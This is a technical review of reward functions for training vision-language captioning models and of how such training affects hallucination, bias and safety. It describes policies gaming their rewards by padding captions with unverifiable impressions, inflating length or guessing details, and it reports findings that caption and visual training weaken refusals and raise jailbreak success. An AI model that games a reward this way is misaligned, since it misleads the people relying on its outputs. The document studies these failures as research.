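An object list doesn't show whether the dog is on the sofa or behind it. In the example above, "a laptop sits on the floor" received a full point although the laptop was next to the dog. SCAPO would also give "a green dog" the same reward as "a brown dog".

If "lamp" isn't one of the 160 labels, a part that mentions only a lamp loses 0.1 whether or not the lamp exists. This gives the policy a small incentive to leave out real lamps, and it makes the penalty for inventing a lamp only a tenth of the penalty for inventing a cat.

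A policy can also learn to mention the objects on the reward's list instead of learning to describe images more fully. When Long and colleagues trained with COCO's 80 labels, coverage of those objects rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, but coverage of DOPA's 160 objects rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With DOPA's labels, coverage rose by 19 points on DOPA's list and by 9 on AMBER's. Training with the longer list generalized better, but the gain was still largest for the objects on the reward's list.

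Checkers that read free text, like those in FeedQuill and CCCaption, can judge relations and colours. They are less reliable on these than on objects if they resemble the generative scorers that lost accuracy on swapped objects and positions. Mood is even harder to check, because whether a room feels peaceful has no definite answer, and a lenient checker will probably accept the claim that it does. Under FeedQuill's reward, such a claim raises the count and probably the share of accepted claims, so a policy could increase its reward by adding harmless impressions. SCAPO penalizes these impressions, which would be a mistake if the user had asked about the mood.

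### Similar judges in training and testing

Training rewards and benchmarks often check captions in the same way, sometimes with models from the same family. FeedQuill's reward and DCScore both split captions into claims and use a vision-language model to check each one. FeedQuill uses open models and DCScore uses GPT-4o, but these models may share some errors. After training with FeedQuill, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.65 on DeCapBench, which uses DCScore, above GPT-4o's 53.44. On WildVision, a test of general conversation about images, it scored 59.60 against GPT-4o's 89.41. The model became very good at what DCScore measures, but that doesn't mean it describes or understands images better than GPT-4o.

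Tang and colleagues used a Qwen3-VL judge in training and a larger Qwen3-VL model to pick the better of two captions in one of their tests. In VCap's human evaluation, a Qwen3-VL model proposed errors and people decided whether to confirm them. An error that these related models all miss could therefore go unpenalized in training and undetected in testing.

DCScore correlates with human ratings, but people rated captions from models that had not trained on this kind of reward, so the correlation may not hold for models that have. PAC-S agreed with people better than CLIPScore did, but captioners still exploited it.

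Tests with human labels are therefore more convincing, even though they cover only objects. On such tests, FeedQuill had a low CHAIR rate, and SCAPO gained 6.3 points on AMBER and 6.4 on COCO's original labels. SCAPO gained more than twice as much, 14.5 points, on labels made the same way as its training labels.

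## Rewards for what a text-only reader can do with the caption

A usefulness reward depends on how many questions about the image a text-only reader can answer correctly from the caption. Models trained this way write far more informative captions. But their captions also grow long, and a false claim lowers the reward only if it changes an answer.

### How CapRL turns questions into a reward

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, treat a caption as good if it is useful to a reader without the picture. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, for example, the reader can say what colour the frisbee is. Their method has five steps:

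1. **Write the questions.** A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes several multiple-choice questions about each image. The images include photographs, charts and documents.
2. **Filter the questions.** A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tries each question with and without the image. A question stays only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong without it. About 75,000 images remained after this step.
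3. **Write the captions.** The policy, which also starts as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes a group of captions for each image. It doesn't see the questions.
4. **Answer from the caption.** The text-only reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives a caption and a question and picks an option. CapRL shuffles the options each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.
5. **Reward the policy.** The reward is the share of correct answers, and GRPO, with a penalty for drift, makes the more useful captions more probable.

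If the reader M answers N sampled questions $q_k$ with correct answers $a_k$, the reward for caption c is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[M(c, q_k) = a_k\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The filter removes questions that a reader could answer from general knowledge, such as the colour of a ripe banana. It also keeps only questions that the policy could already answer by looking at the picture, because the filtering model is the untrained policy. The reward therefore mostly teaches the policy to write down what it can already see, and does less to help it see details that it used to miss.

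CapRL needs few questions per image. In a test with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average over five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it only to 48.5. The policy writes the caption without being given the question, so it probably learns to mention anything a question might cover. Sampling more answers per caption helps slightly more than adding questions beyond the first, because a single answer is partly luck. Going from one answer to four raised the average from 47.3 to 48.4.

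### What CapRL improved

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, a framework in which a language model answers benchmark questions from a caption alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the eleven benchmarks and the average over all eleven. For the two judge-based rewards, included for comparison, a model rated each caption directly.

| Captioner | Training reward | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | Average |
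|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 74.9 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

With CapRL, the 3-billion-parameter model matched one 24 times its size. The largest gains were on charts and infographics, where a caption can list numbers and labels for a reader to look up.

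However, Prism is similar to the training reward. In both, a text-only model answers questions from a caption, and the reader in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The policy hasn't just memorised answers, because the questions are different, but these similarities make a high score unsurprising.

A second experiment is less circular. Xing and colleagues had the trained captioner, CapRL-3B, describe 5 million images, then trained new vision-language models on these captions. The new models answered questions by looking at images, so they could not benefit from captions that merely suit a text-only reader. Replacing the captions in an existing collection, ShareGPT4V, with CapRL's captions for the same images raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7. Doing the same with another collection, DenseFusion, raised the average from 57.1 to 59.9.

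The benefit was again uneven. A model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model scored 43.9 on InfoVQA without this training stage and 56.2 when the stage used a million CapRL captions. On two tests that use everyday photographs, its score went from 61.5 to 61.6 on GQA and stayed at 55.1 on RealWorldQA. Neither experiment measured what share of the statements in the captions was true.

### How judge-based rewards drifted

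The two judges in the comparison pushed caption length in opposite directions. UnifiedReward, a model trained to rate images and text, had many short captions written for image generators in its training data, and it scored short captions higher. The policy's captions shrank during training until it wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored long captions higher, and the policy trained with it learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

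Xing and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that using a vision-language model as a judge is "fundamentally unreliable". Both judges were small and rated whole captions, and the policy trained with the Qwen judge still scored 2.6 points above the untrained model on Prism. VCap, which gives its judge a second caption for comparison, also improved both factuality and coverage. Xing and colleagues' experiment does show that a judge's preference for a certain caption length can dominate training, and that a reader that has to answer questions at least can't reward an empty caption.

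### What CapRL++ changes

Rewards based on a text-only reader also favor longer captions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, June 2026) extended CapRL to video and reported that captions kept growing during training, because a longer caption covers more possible questions. Without a length limit, more than 30% of responses ran so long that the software cut them off. In theory, any reward that increases with coverage and doesn't penalize extra words should produce this growth.

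CapRL++ adds two terms to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is again the reader's accuracy. The length term $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. With this term, caption length stabilized and video benchmark results stayed about the same. The term stops captions from growing indefinitely but doesn't make them brief, since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.

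The format term applies to video and checks that the timestamps in a description are valid and in order. Some video questions also ask when an event happens, such as a man opening a blue door, so a description without times loses reward.

Yang and colleagues used Prism to train Qwen3-VL-4B on images and then on videos. Its average on video benchmarks rose from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 scored by a model with 235 billion parameters. Its score for locating events in time rose from 10.4 to 21.4. Starting with images helped slightly. On a smaller set of video benchmarks, the two-stage model averaged 26.1, compared with 25.0 after training on video alone.

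### False claims that nobody asks about

The main weakness of a usefulness reward is that a caption can help the reader answer every question and still contain false statements. Suppose the reader has to answer four questions about the photograph of the dog on the sofa: what colour the sofa is, what object is beside the dog, whether that object is open, and what is behind the sofa. Each question has four options, and the reader guesses at random when the caption doesn't help.

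| Caption | Expected correct answers | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa. | 1.75 of 4 | 0 |
| A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa beside an open laptop, with a window behind the sofa. | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| The same, plus "A red rug covers the floor and a clock hangs on the wall." | 4 of 4 | 2 |

The invented rug and clock do not lower the reward. Over a long training run, a question about a rug may come up for some image, but most claims in a long caption will never be tested.

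The reward also encourages guessing on details that the questions cover. If the policy leaves a detail out, the reader still has a 25% chance of picking the right option. If the policy states the detail, the reader is right as often as the policy is. Stating it therefore raises the expected reward whenever the policy has more than a 25% chance of being right. The threshold is 50% under a claim-by-claim reward that adds a point for each true claim and subtracts one for each false claim.

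The results for CapRL++ fit this pattern. On HAT, a captioning benchmark, training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's coverage from 59.3 to 73.7, above the 72-billion-parameter model's 69.7. Factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, below the larger model's 83.8. Nearly all of the improvement was in how much the captions mentioned.

Precision fell on video. The table compares Qwen3-VL-4B's scores on two benchmarks, Dream-1K and CaReBench, before and after training. Recall is the share of the reference description that the caption covers, and precision is the share of the caption that the judge accepts.

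| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in precision partly to true details that the shorter reference descriptions leave out, but they acknowledge that longer captions also contain occasional hallucinations. They don't measure how much each contributes. On Dream-1K, they had already written denser references and told the judge to be lenient about plausible extra details, yet precision still fell by seven points, so at least some of that drop is probably due to real errors.

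One example of such errors is CapRL-3B's caption for a photograph of a pigeon on a statue's head. A human reference describes a stone hand reaching towards the bird, but the model's caption describes a gloved hand, "likely belonging to a gardener", and adds that the person might be feeding the pigeon.

### Other ways to test a description

Vision-SR1, from August 2025, uses one model as both captioner and reader. The model first describes the image, then answers the question from that description alone. If the answer is correct, the description earns a reward. This avoids running a second model, but the description can be narrower than a CapRL caption. A CapRL caption has to support any question, whereas the model in Vision-SR1 is given the question before it writes and can leave out everything else. A model may also be more likely than another reader to answer correctly from its own vague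 or odd wording. SafeCap, which a later section covers, applies a related idea to safety decisions.

CapPO uses captions differently. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had misread the picture in 51.3% of its mistakes on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. They also gave captions to a text-only reasoning model, which correctly answered 66.1% of the questions in another collection when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the captions and 75.3% when a 72-billion-parameter model did. A good caption can therefore contain most of the information such questions require.

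In CapPO, a large outside model writes a caption for each training image, with the question in view. The policy answers from the image and gets 1 point for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. An extra loss penalises the policy if its answer would have been much less or more probable given the caption c instead of the image I:

$$L_{\text{cap}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)\right)$$

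CapPO also changes how strongly each answer counts. Let $D_i$ be this divergence for answer i, rescaled within its group so that the average is zero, and let $A_i$ be the usual GRPO advantage. CapPO multiplies $A_i$ by

$$w_i = e^{-\beta D_i\, \mathrm{sgn}(A_i)}$$

and keeps the weight within fixed bounds. Take β = 0.5 and an answer with a divergence one unit above average. If it has a positive advantage, its weight is 0.61, so training reinforces it less. If it has a negative advantage, its weight is 1.65, so training discourages it more. The policy thus gains less from answers that are right but don't fit the caption.

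Tu and colleagues report gains over the untrained model of 6.0 points on mathematical benchmarks and 2.4 on general ones. These gains include any that ordinary training on correct answers would have produced. CapPO never rewards the policy for writing a caption, so the results cover only its answers, not its descriptions of images. The policy also depends on the outside captions, so if one describes a chart incorrectly, the penalty pulls the policy towards that error.

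Cycle rewards use a reconstruction instead of questions. CycleReward, from 2025, gives the caption to an image generator and compares the new picture with the original. If the caption doesn't mention that a sofa is blue, the generator will probably produce one of another colour, which lowers the similarity. The score also depends on the generator, which may leave out a correct detail or add a likely one that the caption omitted.

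*Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026), from October, recovers a region instead of a whole image. The policy sees a marked part of a picture, describes it, and then has to find the region again from the description. The reward depends on the overlap between the original region $\mathcal{R}$ and K attempts to find it:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}_k)$$

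The score S measures the overlap between the region the model picks from a description and the marked region, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In a photograph of two dogs, the description "the dog" may lead the model to the right one half the time, with an overlap of 0.9, and to the wrong one otherwise, with an overlap of 0, for an average of 0.45. "The brown dog asleep on the sofa" might score 0.9 every time. The same model writes the descriptions and locates the regions, and it learns from both tasks, so training needs marked regions but no reference captions or outside judge.

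A policy could exploit the reward by writing the location into the description. In the video version, where a region is a stretch of time, the method penalises timestamps in the description and removes them before the search.

This training improved localisation most clearly, raising average overlap on GroundingSuite, a test of finding what a text refers to, from 57.5% to 68.2%. Descriptions also improved. Accuracy on DLC-Bench, which checks individual facts in descriptions of regions, rose from 61.9% to 67.8%. But the reward only measures whether the description picks out the right region. "The brown dog with a green collar" will still lead to the brown dog even if the dog has no collar, just as DiscriTune's captions could identify an image despite an error.

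### BalCapRL compares the rewards on different tests

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, tested what happens when captions trained for one purpose face a test designed for another. This is a different group from the developers of FeedQuill. They published the comparison in May 2026 and used three benchmarks:

- CaptionQA has a text-only model answer questions from the caption, so it resembles CapRL's reward.
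- CapArena compares two models' captions of the same image and asks which is better. Wins raise a model's score and losses lower it, so scores can be negative.
- DCScore is the claim-based score from FeedQuill's developers.

All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. RubiCap is another training method, in which several strong models write a separate list of marking criteria for each image. Length is the average caption length on CapArena, as measured in the paper.

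| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA, by far the most, but lost 16.6 points on CapArena while its captions tripled in length. BalCapRL gained 5.0 points on CaptionQA and 30.2 on CapArena, while its captions grew by about a third.

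CapRL gained 5.3 points on DCScore, so its loss on CapArena doesn't show that its captions became less accurate. Ye and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive length and poor fluency, and the examples support this. CapRL-3B's caption of a carved pumpkin has ten numbered points and stops mid-sentence.

The comparison is between finished models that differ in more than their rewards. CapRL used a training mixture with many charts and documents, whereas BalCapRL used about 90,000 images from ShareGPT4V with new reference captions written by GPT-5-mini. Some of BalCapRL's advantage may come from the data or from the stronger models that supplied captions and judgements.

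### BalCapRL's three rewards and its length gate

BalCapRL gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, splits the caption and the reference caption into claims and then assesses the claims.

**Precision** is the share of the caption's claims that are both true and about something a person could point to in the picture. For example, "a red door" counts if the picture shows one, but "adds depth to the scene" doesn't, even if viewers would agree with it.

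**Coverage** is the share of the reference caption's claims that the new caption mentions or implies.

**Language quality** is the average of marks for clarity, fluency and coherence.

The length gate sets the language score to 0 if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference caption. For a reference of 200 tokens, captions of 100 to 400 tokens keep their score. Length has no direct effect within that range, so the policy can explore different lengths early in training. A penalty that grew with the difference in length would push it towards the reference length from the start.

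Ye and colleagues removed each part in turn. The three rewards have equal weights in this table, but in the main experiment precision had a third of the weight of the others.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
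| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| No length gate | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Without the language reward, the model behaved much like CapRL. It wrote long captions and scored high on CaptionQA but poorly on CapArena. This is better evidence than comparing finished models, because the images and the judge stayed the same. But removing the language reward also disables the gate, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

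Without the precision reward, the CapArena score hardly changed, but DCScore fell below the untrained model's. A judge comparing whole captions can evidently miss a drop in accuracy, so CapArena alone is a poor guide to faithfulness. CaptionQA alone is also a poor guide, since its score stayed well above its starting value despite this drop.

The pointing rule mattered most for CapArena. Without it, the policy filled its captions with remarks that a checker could not easily judge false. For example, it described three stone blocks by saying that the scene "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility" and praising the beauty of nature. Other claim-checking rewards, such as FeedQuill's, can be exploited in the same way. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the pointing rule also gives no credit for reasonable inferences, such as that a group of people is a family.

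Without the gate, captions shrank to an average of 81, as one would expect if the policy learned to avoid mistakes by writing shorter captions. With only an upper limit, captions still averaged 80. Raising the upper limit from 2 to 4 times the reference length, with the lower limit in place, increased DCScore from 52.0 to 55.4 but lowered CapArena from −19.0 to −54.0.

Small differences in CapArena scores mean little, because the paper reports both −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same version of the method.

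### Why adding the rewards first hides trade-offs

With several rewards, ordinary GRPO adds them into one number for each caption and then compares the numbers within the group. Two captions with the same total get the same advantage, whatever the total consists of. BalCapRL instead follows an earlier method, GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

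Here $r_{i,k}$ is reward k for caption i, and $w_k$ is its weight. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. The following example uses invented scores for three captions on two equally weighted rewards, and omits the last step.

| Caption | Precision | Coverage | Sum | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | +0.71 | +1.68 |
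| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | +0.71 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.41 | −2.04 |

Captions A and B have the same sum, so adding precision and coverage before normalising ranks them equally. Normalising each score first favours A. Precision varies little in this group, and only A scores higher than the rest on it. Coverage varies much more, so B's lead of 0.10 over A counts for less.

Ye and colleagues prove that, in general, adding the rewards before normalising them makes a caption's advantage depend only on its total reward when the other captions stay fixed. They therefore establish that this method discards information, but not that using the information leads to better captions. If the weights exactly capture the intended trade-off between precision and coverage, A and B are equally good. Normalising each reward separately also changes the effective weights from group to group and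 can magnify noise in a reward that barely varies.

The experiment is more persuasive than the proof. With the rewards added first, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all three benchmarks. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the comparison tried only one setting, and the simpler method might have worked with different weights.

### Are correct final answers enough?

A rival view is that models don't need a caption reward. Developers can instead reward correct final answers to questions about images. A model that misreads an image will tend to answer incorrectly, so this training should also improve perception, without question filters, readers or judges. Researchers reported in October 2025 that this kind of training does improve perception.

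The argument is strongest when the aim is to answer questions. CapPO's results suggest there is more to gain even then, because Tu and colleagues report that it led to fewer perception errors than the methods they compared it to. A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly, especially when there are only a few options.

Under a final-answer reward, the model can still look at the image when it answers, whereas a text-only reader has only the description. The model can write that a blue sofa is red, look at the image again, correctly answer "blue" and get the full reward. A text-only reader would have answered "red", and the description would have lost reward. Final-answer training may therefore produce a model that sees better without describing images more faithfully. Neither approach penalises a false claim that is irrelevant to the question.

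### Use in released models

CapRL-3B and the RubiCap models are public, but all are research captioners. Ye and colleagues at Apple developed BalCapRL and applied it to open models, LLaVA-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, but they don't report using it in a product. No developer appears to have reported training a widely used general model with a text-only reader's accuracy as the reward.

Such a reward could still affect other models through training data. CapRL's developers have used CapRL-3B to caption 5 million images for training new models. Any false details in those captions, including ones that no question tested, become examples for those models to imitate.

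## What training for faithfulness alone does to safety

A caption reward measures how well a text describes an image, but not whether the model should give that description to the person asking. Researchers have run few safety tests on models trained for faithfulness, and the results are mixed. In the one direct test of a similarity reward, training on CLIPScore slightly increased the share of captions that got a person's gender wrong. There is stronger evidence that other kinds of visual training weaken refusals.

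### When an accurate caption is the problem

Suppose a parcel beside the sleeping dog has a label showing the owner's name and home address. A caption that copies the label is accurate. A claim-by-claim reward would count the name and address as two more true claims, and a text-only reader could use them to say who the parcel is for. The caption is useful if the owner can't read the label and wants help, but if a stranger took the photograph through a window, it tells them who lives there. The caption scores the same in both cases because these rewards depend on the image and the output, not on who is asking or why.

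Refusals score poorly under the same rewards. "I can't help with that" contains no claims about the image, so its coverage is zero, and a text-only reader could only guess at the answers. If one rollout in a GRPO group is a refusal and the others describe the picture, the refusal will probably get the lowest reward. Training then makes refusing less likely, even if it was the right response.

A refusal also says nothing about whether the model could see the answer. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models the same visual questions with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. This is a narrower kind of safety than refusing harmful requests. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B went from never abstaining to abstaining on 32% of questions from VQAv2, a general test, and 56% of those from POPE. (The published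 table has 0.32 and 0.56 under a percentage heading, but with 2,000 questions per test these can only be proportions.)

They then corrupted the images and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the first word of its response. The image still influenced that word when the model abstained. That alone doesn't prove the model had the correct answer available, but suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing brought back answers based on the image.

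*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes MultiTrust-X, a benchmark that includes tests of privacy. The models recognised private information in pictures with an average accuracy of 72.3%, but most did no better than guessing when the task needed more complex reasoning. They leaked more sensitive information when they could read it as text in the image than when the question relied on other visual cues. This matters for caption training because CapRL's largest gains were on charts and infographics, where a good caption copies out a lot of text.

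In one test, adding an image, even an irrelevant one, also made models less likely to refuse requests for personal details from earlier in a conversation. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of these requests without an image, 26% with an irrelevant image and 1.5% with a relevant one. For Qwen-VL-Plus, the figures were 38%, 28% and 13%. These are older models, and the results don't show how current ones behave.

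### Gender errors after training on CLIPScore

The parcel label is a problem even for a perfect scorer. A biased scorer adds a different one, because it can reward a false statement that fits a stereotype. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested whether CLIPScore does this and whether the bias spreads to a captioner trained on it. (They are a different group from the developers of DA-DPO.)

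Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 images of people, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image has two captions that differ only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". The scorer is correct if it gives the higher score to the caption that matches the person's apparent gender. They computed its accuracy separately for images of men and of women, and called a concept biased if the two accuracies differed significantly. They considered only two genders and judged them by appearance.

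CLIPScore was biased on 54.86% of the concepts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. It was more accurate for women with "makeup artist" and "necklace", and for men with "miner" and "basketball". A scorer like this apparently uses the profession or object as a clue to the person's gender. In one example, the wrong caption scored 0.75 and the right one 0.72.

A second test is closer to what happens in training. Qiu and colleagues took captions written by FIBER, a captioning model, and corrected the ones that used "man" or "woman" wrongly. CLIPScore preferred the uncorrected caption in 53.7% of cases, which is slightly worse than chance.

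They then trained FIBER with CLIPScore as the reward. At each step the model wrote five captions, and the training weighted them by their scores. On the researchers' own dataset, gender errors rose from 6.3% (95% confidence interval 6.07% to 6.52%) to 6.8% (6.58% to 7.03%). The captioner itself was biased on 61.3% of concepts, up from 58.6%.

On COCO, errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. This increase is also described as significant in the text, but it isn't marked as significant in the results table, and the intervals (0.92% to 1.88% and 1.12% to 2.08%) mostly overlap. The increase on the first dataset is real but small, and the COCO result could easily be due to chance.

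To address this, they add CIDEr to CLIPScore. CIDEr compares the caption with human-written ones. The table shows the results on COCO, with CLIPScore multiplied by 100.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6 |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2 |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3 |

The combined score showed no bias on any of the concepts, but the test makes this almost inevitable. The human-style reference caption contains the correct gender word, so a metric that counts shared words will always score the right caption higher. CIDEr also dominates the sum. In one example, changing the gender word lowered CIDEr by 0.28, while CLIPScore's mistake above was only 0.03. For the trained captioners, the differences in the last column are too small to show that the remedy reduced errors. The remedy also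 requires human-written captions for every training image, which CLIPScore was supposed to make unnecessary.

FIBER's language did not collapse under the CLIPScore reward, unlike that of the captioners in earlier experiments. As with DiscriTune, training was short and used a very low learning rate, so a longer run might have amplified the bias further.

### The nearest tests of refusals

No one appears to have published a safety test of a model trained with CSR. The reported results for CLIP-DPO and CapRL cover hallucination, captioning and general ability, so they don't show whether those models became more or less likely to help with harmful requests.

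The closest available evidence comes from RLAIF-V, which uses open models to check the claims in a response. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares RLAIF-V with LLaVA-1.5 7B, visual contrastive decoding and training on VLGuard. Visual contrastive decoding reduces hallucinations without training, and VLGuard is a safety dataset of about 2,000 examples, mostly refusals. A jailbreak is an input designed to get round a model's refusals. Higher scores are better in every column.

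| Model | Basic truthfulness | Truthfulness under misleading input | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.1 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 38.4 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 52.6 | 39.8 | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| VLGuard | 48.0 | 38.8 | 97.6 | 75.2 |

RLAIF-V scored 19 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on jailbreaks and 38 points higher on privacy leaks. According to the accompanying text, resistance to harmful content did not improve significantly, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these scores. Training a model to avoid unsupported claims may have made it more cautious generally, though nobody has tested this explanation. Contrastive decoding also targets hallucination, but its jailbreak score fell by 9 points, so fewer hallucinations don't reliably come with better refusals.

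RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, which learn from human feedback, gave less reassuring results. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both as baselines. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those the same model gave before training. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer safer, so 0.5 means no change.

| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B with RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-RLHF |
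|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 0.452 | 0.562 | 0.435 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.491 | 0.687 | 0.514 |
| SPA-VL | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.446 |
| VLGuard | 0.477 | 0.462 | 0.487 |
| VLSBench | 0.391 | 0.311 | 0.548 |

Qwen2-VL became less safe on all five tests with RLHF-V, although its win rate of 0.491 on one of them was practically a draw. LLaVA-1.5 became safer on two and less safe on three. Win rates don't measure how many answers were harmful. Neither method used an image-text scorer, and human judgements may reflect preferences that a scorer lacks. The results show that training against hallucination can come with a loss of safety, but not what a consistency reward would do.

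Work on text-only models suggests how such a loss could arise. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that makes it state more falsehoods, then pushed that activity in the opposite direction. A moderate push raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 14.4% to 15.6%. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests in AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.2%. A push two and a half times as strong raised accuracy to 26.1% and the success rate to 74.8%.

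Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals, and disabling the 20 with the greatest overlap made the model comply with more harmful requests. If vision-language models have similar heads, a reward that reduces false statements could weaken refusals too. However, the researchers changed the model's activity directly, and their measure of truthfulness did not involve reading images. Small gains in accuracy also reduced safety only slightly in their experiment.

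### Refusals lost through ordinary visual training

Training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used LLaVA's captions and instructions to turn LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained language model, into a vision-language model. Before training, they removed every example whose text or image a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

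Visual training raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 10.4% to 54.4% on text-only tests. With images, the share after training was 96.2%. The training also made the model less overcautious, reducing its refusals of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, from 68% to 19.6%.

This is a concern for caption rewards because much of the data was ordinary image descriptions. But the training was far more extensive than a typical reward run. It taught a text-only model to use images through imitation, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. A short GRPO run with such a penalty would probably change the model less.

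Reasoning training can have a similar effect. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* that attacks from the Hades benchmark succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it.

Lee and colleagues also tried to restore the lost refusals with VLGuard:

| Training | Harmful responses, text (%) | Harmful responses, images (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
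|---|---|---|---|
| Visual training only | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Visual and safety training together | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

Mixing in the safety data nearly eliminated harmful responses to image requests but reduced them only slightly for text requests. Training on the safety data afterwards fixed both problems, but the model then refused almost three quarters of the harmless questions. Its average score on three general tests also fell from about 64% to 42%, almost entirely because one score dropped from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two fell by only a few points. A problem with the answer format might explain such a drop better than a loss of visual ability.

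Safety training on text doesn't automatically protect against harmful requests with images. With another language model, preference training on text-only safety data lowered the rate of harmful responses from 64.7% to 40.9% for text requests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% for requests with images.

### Refusals that disappear when the answer is a box

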